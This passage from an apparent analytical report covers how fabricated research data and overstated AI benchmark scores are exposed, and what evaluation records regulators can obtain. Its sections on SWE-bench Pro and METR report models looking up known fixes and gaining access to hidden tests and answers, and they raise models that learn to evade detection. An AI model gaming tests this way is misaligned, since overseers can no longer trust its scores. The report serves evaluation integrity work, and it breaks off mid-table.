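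Investigators must set the threshold before they test the data, so that they cannot adjust it to catch a particular suspect. According to Carlisle, the *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated trials with a baseline p-value below 0.01. Even an extremely small p-value can rule out only chance, not honest error. PREDIMED, a trial of Mediterranean diets that the journal investigated, had a p-value below 10⁻²¹. The journal retracted the paper, but Carlisle lists the trial as the only one of his earlier discoveries of false data that did not involve deceit.

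Requesting raw data from everyone would avoid singling out countries or people. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how *Anaesthesia* requested patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial it sent for peer review during nine months in 2023 and 2024. The obstacle is the time needed to examine the data. Ioannidis reports that Carlisle spent an average of three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet. At that rate, examining 1,000 datasets would take 3,000 hours, while examining only the 65 flagged ones would take 195 hours.

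The accused should be able to see the analysis and respond before the regulator reaches a finding. Imanishi-Kari could not cross-examine the witnesses against her until 1995, nine years after the dispute began. By then she could hardly be expected to remember which printer had produced a tape, and the panel did not hold it against her. She had offered to let investigators repeat the questioned experiments, but as far as the panel knew, nobody had accepted. Repeating them might have given better evidence about her results than the colour of the tapes did, though a successful repeat would not have proved that she did the original work.

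### Should regulators publish their tests?

A forger who knows which tests a regulator uses can run them before submitting the data, which takes seconds with GRIM. Suppose publishing a check reduces its sensitivity from 80% to 20% because most forgers learn to pass it. It now flags only four of the 20 false datasets in 1,000 but still flags 49 honest ones, so less than 8% of its flags are right. A check that forgers have learned to pass is therefore both less useful and less fair, because a larger share of the people it flags are innocent.

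If a test is secret, outside experts cannot measure its error rates, and an accused laboratory cannot show that the null model is wrong for its instruments. That objection succeeded in Imanishi-Kari's appeal, and she could not have raised it if ORI had kept its methods secret.

Publicity may also deter people. In the Dutch survey, researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect questionable practices were less likely to admit to fabrication or falsification. This is a correlation, and it concerns beliefs about reviewers rather than any particular test.

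A reasonable compromise is to publish the methods and their error rates but choose at random, without warning, which laboratories must provide original instrument files or stored samples. A forger who knew about these inspections would still find them hard to pass, because they would need false files or samples ready for every test.

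## How have overstated AI benchmark results been exposed?

A benchmark score can mislead for several reasons, and only some of them involve dishonesty. Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 62% on 500 programming problems. Other people may run the same test and get a much lower score. The 62% may be genuine but belong to a special version of the model that customers cannot use. The model may have looked up the answers during the test. Or the test may reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. These faults require different checks, so a score that passes one check may still fail another.

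### A score nobody could reproduce

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing startup HyperWrite, announced a model called Reflection 70B. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* reports that he called it the world's top open-source model and said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. Outsiders ran the tests and could not match his figures, and five days after the announcement Shumer wrote, "I got ahead of myself."

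Anyone who repeats a test needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. If a model solves 62% of 500 tasks, chance typically moves the score by about 2 percentage points or less, so a score of 45% on a second run would need an explanation.

Some critics accused Shumer of fraud. Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* reports that he acknowledged the doubts and promised a transparent account, but did not clearly explain the discrepancy. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had provided the platform for training the model, admitted that the advertised scores had not been reproducible. He later published a post-mortem and files that let others repeat the work. According to VentureBeat, Shumer said he was still validating the model himself and still believed in the approach.

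The failed re-runs show that the scores were unsupported, but not that anybody invented them. An outsider could not tell whether the cause was a bug in the scoring program, a damaged copy of the model or a made-up number. The transcripts and settings from the original test could show which explanation is right, much as the instrument file distinguishes a forged tablet result from a copying error.

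### A different model from the one released

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it entered a version of one of them, Maverick, that the public could not download. Meta disclosed in its fine print that this was an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

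LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version of Meta's model to its rankings, where it placed below several older models. Willison (2025) reproduces LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants".

Meta's LMArena entry resembles the clean car that Mexico City's testing stations substituted for a dirty one, except that Meta partly disclosed the substitution. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta correctly put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not warn readers that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

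The closest thing to evidence of intent came later, from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His seniority makes this a serious admission, but he made it in an interview while leaving on poor terms, and he didn't say who made the decision or what they thought the rules allowed.

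In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models. They found that LMArena let a few favoured companies privately test several variants at once and publish only the best score. Meta had as many as 27 private variants in the Arena in the month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every score was obtained honestly. Suppose the 27 variants are equally good, and each one's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. For the same reason, a bad batch of tablets can pass if the laboratory tests it often enough. The variants probably differed in quality, so some of the advantage may have been real, but only for users who received the winning variant. Rating that variant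 again using only new votes would remove the bias from selecting the highest score.

Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, which had models in the Arena and had complained that they appeared in too few contests. Their interest in the outcome does not affect the arithmetic. Their main proposal was to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. This would serve the same purpose for leaderboards as the FDA's rules on failing results do for drug laboratories. They also wanted a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time.

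### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The case of OpenAI's model o3 is less clear. The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models solved about 2%. On 18 April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

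Most of the gap may come from differences between the tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing time per problem, or a different set of problems. Extra computing time can raise a score a lot. For example, a model may find the right answer in only 40% of its attempts, while its wrong answers are all different. If it makes 100 attempts and submits the most common answer, it will almost always be right.

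BusinessGhana points out that the December announcement also contained a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released model for cost and practical use, according to Candid.Technology. This explanation is plausible, and it means the headline figure was for a system customers could not buy.

There was also a conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, and Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. A developer with the solutions could train its model on them. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Epoch's Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had not trained on them but said Epoch could not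 vouch for OpenAI's score until Epoch had run its own test.

The 50 withheld solutions allow a direct check for memorisation, since a model that had memorised the others should do much worse on those 50 problems. But with so few problems, the check can detect only a large difference. A model that can solve 25% of such problems without memorised answers would usually solve between about 7 and 18 of the 50. Epoch's lower result does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers or meant to mislead anyone.

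### Answers that the model looked up

Exposing a model that looks up the answers to a test requires someone to read the transcripts. Re-running the test will not expose it, because the model can look up the answers again.

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects, with 731 tasks in its public part. The model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and must change the program so that it passes tests the model has not seen. Human programmers solved these problems long ago, so the solutions are often on the internet.

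Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor used an AI model to review all 731 transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, without telling the auditing model which attempts had passed. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. The fix usually came from the public web, and less often from the project's stored history, which included later changes.

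Cursor then blocked both routes and reran the test. The score for Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point.

If Opus 4.8 could have passed those tasks only by retrieving the fix, its score would have fallen by about 55 points rather than 14, so it could evidently solve most of them unaided. The transcripts show how the model got its answers, and the second run estimates how much retrieval raised its score. The estimate is rough because cutting off the internet also removes legitimate help, such as documentation. Jain also found that instructions to keep working without stopping led to more retrieval attempts.

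Cursor sells a competing model, Composer, and Jain recommends private benchmarks like the one his company built. But he reported that Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the audit more credible. He gives no error rate for the auditing model, so the 63% is less certain than the drop in scores. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already stopped using the benchmark after it also found that some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The maintainers of the SWE-bench software have since removed later changes from the stored histories.

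None of this shows that Anthropic or Cursor intended their models to look up answers. Whether doing so counts as cheating depends on the rules of the test, because a programmer at work may be expected to search for an existing fix. The score is misleading if a developer presents it as a measure of solving problems without looking up answers.

### Three time horizons for one model

Sometimes the way a tester counts cheating determines the result. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

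METR counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In some attempts it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate of its time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
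|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (6 out of 12) if the tester discards the eight attempts. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved any of the eight honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding the attempts leaves less evidence, even though it looks neutral, and METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

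METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. That seems better than choosing one, even though its usual method gives 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

OpenAI had given METR the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. METR warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. A transcript that appears to show no misbehavior may therefore contain some that the reader missed.

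### Tests that were themselves wrong

A reproducible, honestly earned score can also be misleading if the test is faulty. OpenAI audited two widely used programming benchmarks in 2026.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which experts screened in 2024 to remove bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.

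That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that could solve none of them honestly could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. These faults make models look worse than they are.

The audit also found a fault that inflates models' scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its chain of thought showed that it knew about a later version of the software. The model had probably seen the answers already, just as a student who gives the same wrong answer as a faulty answer key has probably seen the key.

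OpenAI then used one model to prompt three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so their training data had included at least part of the benchmark. The prompting model had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for such leaks. The results don't show that any company deliberately trained on the benchmark, because the software projects are public and AI developers collect public material in bulk.

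Passing the tests may also not mean that a solution is good enough to use. In March, METR (2026) asked maintainers of three of the 12 software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review the models' solutions. The maintainers would have rejected many that passed the automated tests. METR mixed in the original human solutions, which the projects had already accepted, to show how strict the reviewers were.

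OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. The closer review covered only the flagged tasks, so it may have missed faults in the rest.

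Some of the faulty tests were too strict and others too lenient, so the audit doesn't show whether scores on SWE-bench Pro are too high or too low overall. OpenAI also has an interest in which benchmarks its rivals use. But finding many errors in a benchmark is not unusual. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

An independent re-run would not have revealed such errors. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the research organisation reproduced OpenAI's reported SWE-bench Pro figures for GPT-5.4 when it validated its own testing software. The figures were reproducible even though OpenAI later judged about 30% of the benchmark to be broken.

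### How third-party verification works

In third-party verification, an organisation other than the developer runs the test and publishes the result. Ideally it keeps the tasks secret, chooses the harness, runs the model itself and discloses the settings. The ARC Prize Foundation does this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games as a baseline, and a model's score reflects how many actions it needs compared with them.

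In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games it had not published. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

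| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best result and come from different effort settings, but readers can see this because ARC Prize published all the results.

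OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that ARC Prize's official harness underrated its models, because it discarded their private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI said these settings matched those in its own products.

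ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair comparison between companies, and thinks that a truly general AI should succeed even under those conditions. It now reports results from both the Standard harness and the stronger one. That seems right, because a buyer comparing two models needs the same harness for both, while a regulator who wants to know what a model could do in the hands of a capable user should look at the stronger harness.

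Benchmark scores cause confusion when reports leave out the harness used. Many reports compared the 99.9% on OpenAI's launch page with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. That result remains a vendor's claim until someone independent repeats the run.

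An accurate benchmark score for a preview model can still mislead buyers of the finished product, because a verifier can test only the model it receives. ARC Prize retested o3 after OpenAI released it and found that it did significantly worse than the December 2024 preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

The verifier may also need the developer's permission to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

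## What records of AI tests could a regulator obtain?

METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning because OpenAI had agreed to supply it. Without such an agreement, a regulator needs a legal right to the records, and the developer must have kept them. European law allows regulators to demand the details of a test. Under the American state laws, officials mostly get summaries, although Illinois will let a private auditor see more.

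### What a full record contains

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 310 of 500 programming problems, or 62%. A full record of the test would contain these items:

| Item | Example | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and fingerprint | Release candidate 3, with a code calculated from its weights | Whether customers get the model that took the test |
| Tasks | All 500 problems and their hidden tests | Whether the developer dropped hard problems |
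| Prompts | The instructions before each problem | Whether they contained hints |
| Settings | Harness version, reasoning effort, time limit | Whether a second run used the same conditions |
| Tool access | A code editor but no internet | Whether the model could look up solutions |
| Transcripts | Everything the model received and produced | How it reached each answer |
| Timestamps | The start and end of each attempt | Whether the order of events makes sense |
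| Token counts | 84,000 tokens for problem 17 | Whether a transcript is missing text |
| Grader output | 11 of 12 hidden tests passed, so the attempt failed | Whether the answers justify the score |
| List of all runs | Five runs, one of them stopped after 140 problems | Whether the developer reported only the best |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Their fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the weights file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so two files with the same code can be treated as identical. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. If another AI model graded the answers, the record should also include that model's version and instructions.

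The list of runs matters because every other item can be genuine while the reported score is misleading. If five runs scored 57%, 58%, 59%, 60% and 62%, and the developer reported only the 62%, the complete record of that run would not show the other four. The software should add each run to the list when the run starts. Otherwise a developer could stop a disappointing run and leave no record of it, as an analyst can with a chromatograph that saves data only at the end.

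A developer may want a low score on a safety test. For example, a company that wants to show its model is poor at hacking could report the worst of five runs.

Storage is a weak excuse for deleting transcripts. If each of the 500 problems takes 100,000 tokens, the whole run is 50 million tokens, or roughly 200 megabytes of plain text. The reasons for keeping transcripts confidential are stronger. Transcripts from a biological weapons test may contain dangerous instructions, and publishing a benchmark's problems lets later models train on them. Both risks justify limiting who can read the transcripts, but not deleting them.

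### What developers have to publish

The report that accompanies a new model, often called a system card, usually has a table with the model's name, the benchmark and the score, and perhaps a note on the settings. In the example, the score in the table would be 62%. A reader could not tell from the table how many runs there were or whether the model had internet access. Some system cards also describe tests by outsiders or quote from transcripts, but the developer chooses the quotations.

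California's SB 53 requires little more than published summaries. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large frontier developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must do this when they release a new model or substantially change an old one, and they can do it in a system card.

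The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. A developer therefore has to include a programming score only if it used the score to assess one of those dangers.

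The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, has almost the same list but requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. This would help a regulator compare hundreds of reported scores, but would not give it the test data behind them.

### Who can demand more

| Law | Start | Enforcer | Yearly independent audit? |
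|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 | European Commission | No |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney General | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Attorney General | Yes |

The EU's powers are the broadest. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. That wording is wide enough to include transcripts and lists of runs. Under Article 92, the Commission can also test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when the documents are insufficient.

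The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or by other means. Meta declined to sign. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report with all the relevant evaluation results. The report must explain how they ran and scored the tests and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

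Five sample transcripts can show what a test was like, but they are a poor check for tampering. If a developer had edited 40 of 500 transcripts, a random sample of five would have only about a one-in-three chance of including an edited one. With a sample of 60, the chance would be more than 99%. The developer also draws the samples, so a regulator that suspects manipulation should specify which transcripts it wants.

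American states receive much less. California and Illinois require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators removed these internal assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. A report covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model, but need not include logs.

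New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours, but omits the third-party audits that earlier drafts included. According to the law firm Davis Polk, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the Attorney General can enforce some of its duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amended act is much closer to California's SB 53 than the original was. A regulator in New York should therefore expect to obtain test summaries rather than transcripts.

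Employees may be a better source than the required reports. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. An employee who ran an evaluation could tell the state about runs that were left out of every summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's act has no such protection.

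### The Illinois auditor

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act.

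It is debatable whether this includes transcripts. The auditor has to judge whether the developer complied with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks and published reports. That part also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could reasonably argue that nobody can tell whether a summary of a hacking test is false without seeing the test. A developer could reply that the audit concerns procedures, since the auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor's reading seems better, because a company can follow every procedure on paper and still publish a false result.

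Even when an auditor has access, the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These rules protect trade secrets, but an auditor who cannot copy 500 transcripts can analyse them only with the software the developer allows on site.

State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must send them a redacted copy and publish one, with a short summary. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If the state obtains unredacted reports or auditors' working papers, the act exempts them from public records requests, but it does not require anyone to give them to the state. If the Attorney General sued, the state could seek the underlying records through the court, provided they still existed.

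### How long the records last

In Illinois, the developer must keep the unredacted audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. California and Illinois also require developers to keep for five years any information they redact from a published document.

Neither rule expressly covers a transcript that was never part of such a document. The company in the example could delete its transcripts in April 2028, long before its first audit of that model, and still have every record the act requires it to keep. A drug manufacturer could not delete a chromatograph's electronic files this way. New York's retention rules probably have the same gap, because the amended act closely follows California's.

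Signatories of the EU code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but a description is not the original record. The obvious fix is to require developers to keep transcripts, logs and the list of runs for as long as they must keep the report based on them.

### What a false statement costs

California and Illinois both prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also must not misstate whether they follow their own safety frameworks. These rules usually would not cover an inflated score on an ordinary programming test, although other laws against deceiving customers or investors might.

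A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer accidentally copies 26% as 62%, the statement might be exempt if the developer had sensible checks. A figure that the developer sincerely believed but never checked might not be exempt.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. Illinois set its maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the Illinois law but faces no penalty under the section that sets them. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the same amounts for New York when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and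 said they would apply to false statements.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The EU can impose far larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Supplying only the best run in response to a request for all runs would be giving incomplete information.

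### Who chooses the auditor?

In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors, who greatly under-reported violations. The Illinois act does not require the random assignment, central funding or repeat measurements that Gujarat's reforms included.

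California's governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026, the first of which regulates AI auditors. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also set procedures for suspending these organisations, taking into account misrepresentations in audit reports and failures to keep adequate documentation. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary, and the law does not require any developer to hire such an organisation. A developer may still want to hire one, because a court can consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from the developer's model.

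The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with state law must register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law's rules. The state can remove violators from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. Legislators weakened the bill before it became law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, while the final digest mentions a ban only during the audit. The earlier version also required the state to keep certain reports while an auditor was enrolled and for ten years afterward, a requirement the final digest omits.

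An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told the news service MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for later audit requirements. Congress may require audits before California does. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would make large frontier developers hire federally licensed verification organisations. If it passed, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, provided the state judged the federal audits at least equivalent.

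### Access by promise

Some developers have offered access that American law does not yet require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator working inside a company could see a run as it happens, including one the company later abandons, while an auditor who arrives a year later has to rely on the records the company kept.

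On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, so a company that withheld transcripts from its auditor would break its promise but not the law. The state laws could still apply if the company then misled the public about catastrophic risk.

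The value of either promise depends on the contract between the company and the evaluator. The contract should specify which records the evaluator can see, whether the company can end the arrangement after a bad finding, and whether the evaluator can tell a regulator about missing runs without the company's permission.

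## Which forensic checks would work on AI evaluation records?

Suppose a regulator obtains the full record of the test on 500 programming problems, in which the developer's model scored 62%. Some checks from drug laboratories and clinical trials work well on such a record, but others hardly work. AI records also have an advantage over most physical evidence, such as stored blood, which runs out or degrades. If the developer has kept the model's weights, an inspector can run exactly the same model again.

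### Digits

A benchmark score is a count divided by the number of tasks, so its digits depend mostly on that number. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so every genuine score reported to one decimal place ends in an even digit. With 30 tasks, every score ends in 0, 3 or 7. A terminal-digit test would flag genuine tables of scores, and it would pass invented ones if the forger knew the number of tasks.

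Token counts suit the last-digit test better. They run into the thousands, so their last digits should be about equally common, and someone who made up 500 of them by hand might leave a pattern. But anyone who forges 500 transcripts will almost certainly use a program, which can count the tokens correctly and so avoid that pattern.

### Arithmetic

GRIM, the test for impossible averages, works unchanged on benchmark scores. A model that solves 25 of 30 tasks scores 83.3%, and one that solves 26 scores 86.7%, so a single run cannot score 85%. The average of two runs can, because 51 successes in 60 attempts is 85%. The inspector therefore has to know how many runs there were, whether the developer left out any tasks, and whether the grader gave partial credit.

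When a record reports several related scores, an inspector can also check them against each other. Suppose a filter meant to block dangerous requests blocks 81 of 100 dangerous requests and lets through 850 of 1,000 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 81%, its specificity is 85%, and its accuracy (the share of all 1,100 requests it handled correctly) is 84.6%. Accuracy always lies between the other two, so a report that gave 86% accuracy with these two scores would have to contain a mistake. *mlscorecheck* (2023), which uses the same counts in an example, describes free software with 17 tests of this kind.

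The method comes from *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023). In the simplest version, a program tries every possible number of correct answers in each category and checks whether any combination gives all the reported scores after rounding. If none does, the scores or the description of the test must be wrong.

Fazekas and Kovács checked the scores in 100 papers on programs that trace the blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Some researchers score the whole photograph, while others score only the round area that shows the eye, which excludes a border that is easy to classify. About 30% of the scores fitted neither method.

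Another paper reported predicting premature births with a sensitivity of 91.39%, a specificity of 97.33% and an accuracy of 94.47%. The original data had 38 premature births and 262 others, so that sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 96.6%. But the researchers had generated artificial records of premature births, bringing the number of premature births to 244. With 244 and 262 records, the accuracy comes to 94.47%, as reported. The researchers had therefore probably tested their program on artificial records, some of them closely resembling records it had trained on. Another team had already reached this conclusion by rebuilding the programs from 11 papers, which took far more work.

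The arithmetic in that case showed that the method was bad, not that anyone had invented a result. A developer can also easily pass every test of this kind by changing 285 solved problems to 310 before calculating the percentage.

### Runs that look too alike

Suppose a developer reports five runs, all scoring between 61.8% and 62.2%. Whether this narrow spread is suspicious depends on the tasks as well as the average score.

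Let p_i be the probability that the model solves task i in one run. The result is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). If the tasks are independent, their variances add up. The score is the total divided by n, the number of tasks, which divides the variance by n²:

variance of the score = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n²

A simple binomial model treats every task as equally likely to be solved. For 100 tasks and an average score of 80%, it predicts a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. But if the AI always solves 80 of the tasks and never solves the other 20, every honest run scores exactly 80%. If it always solves 70, never solves 10, and solves the other 20 half the time, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. As long as the tasks are independent, the binomial figure is the largest standard deviation possible for a given average.

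Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs by testing coding models ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use tools.

| Test | Average score | Observed SD | Binomial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
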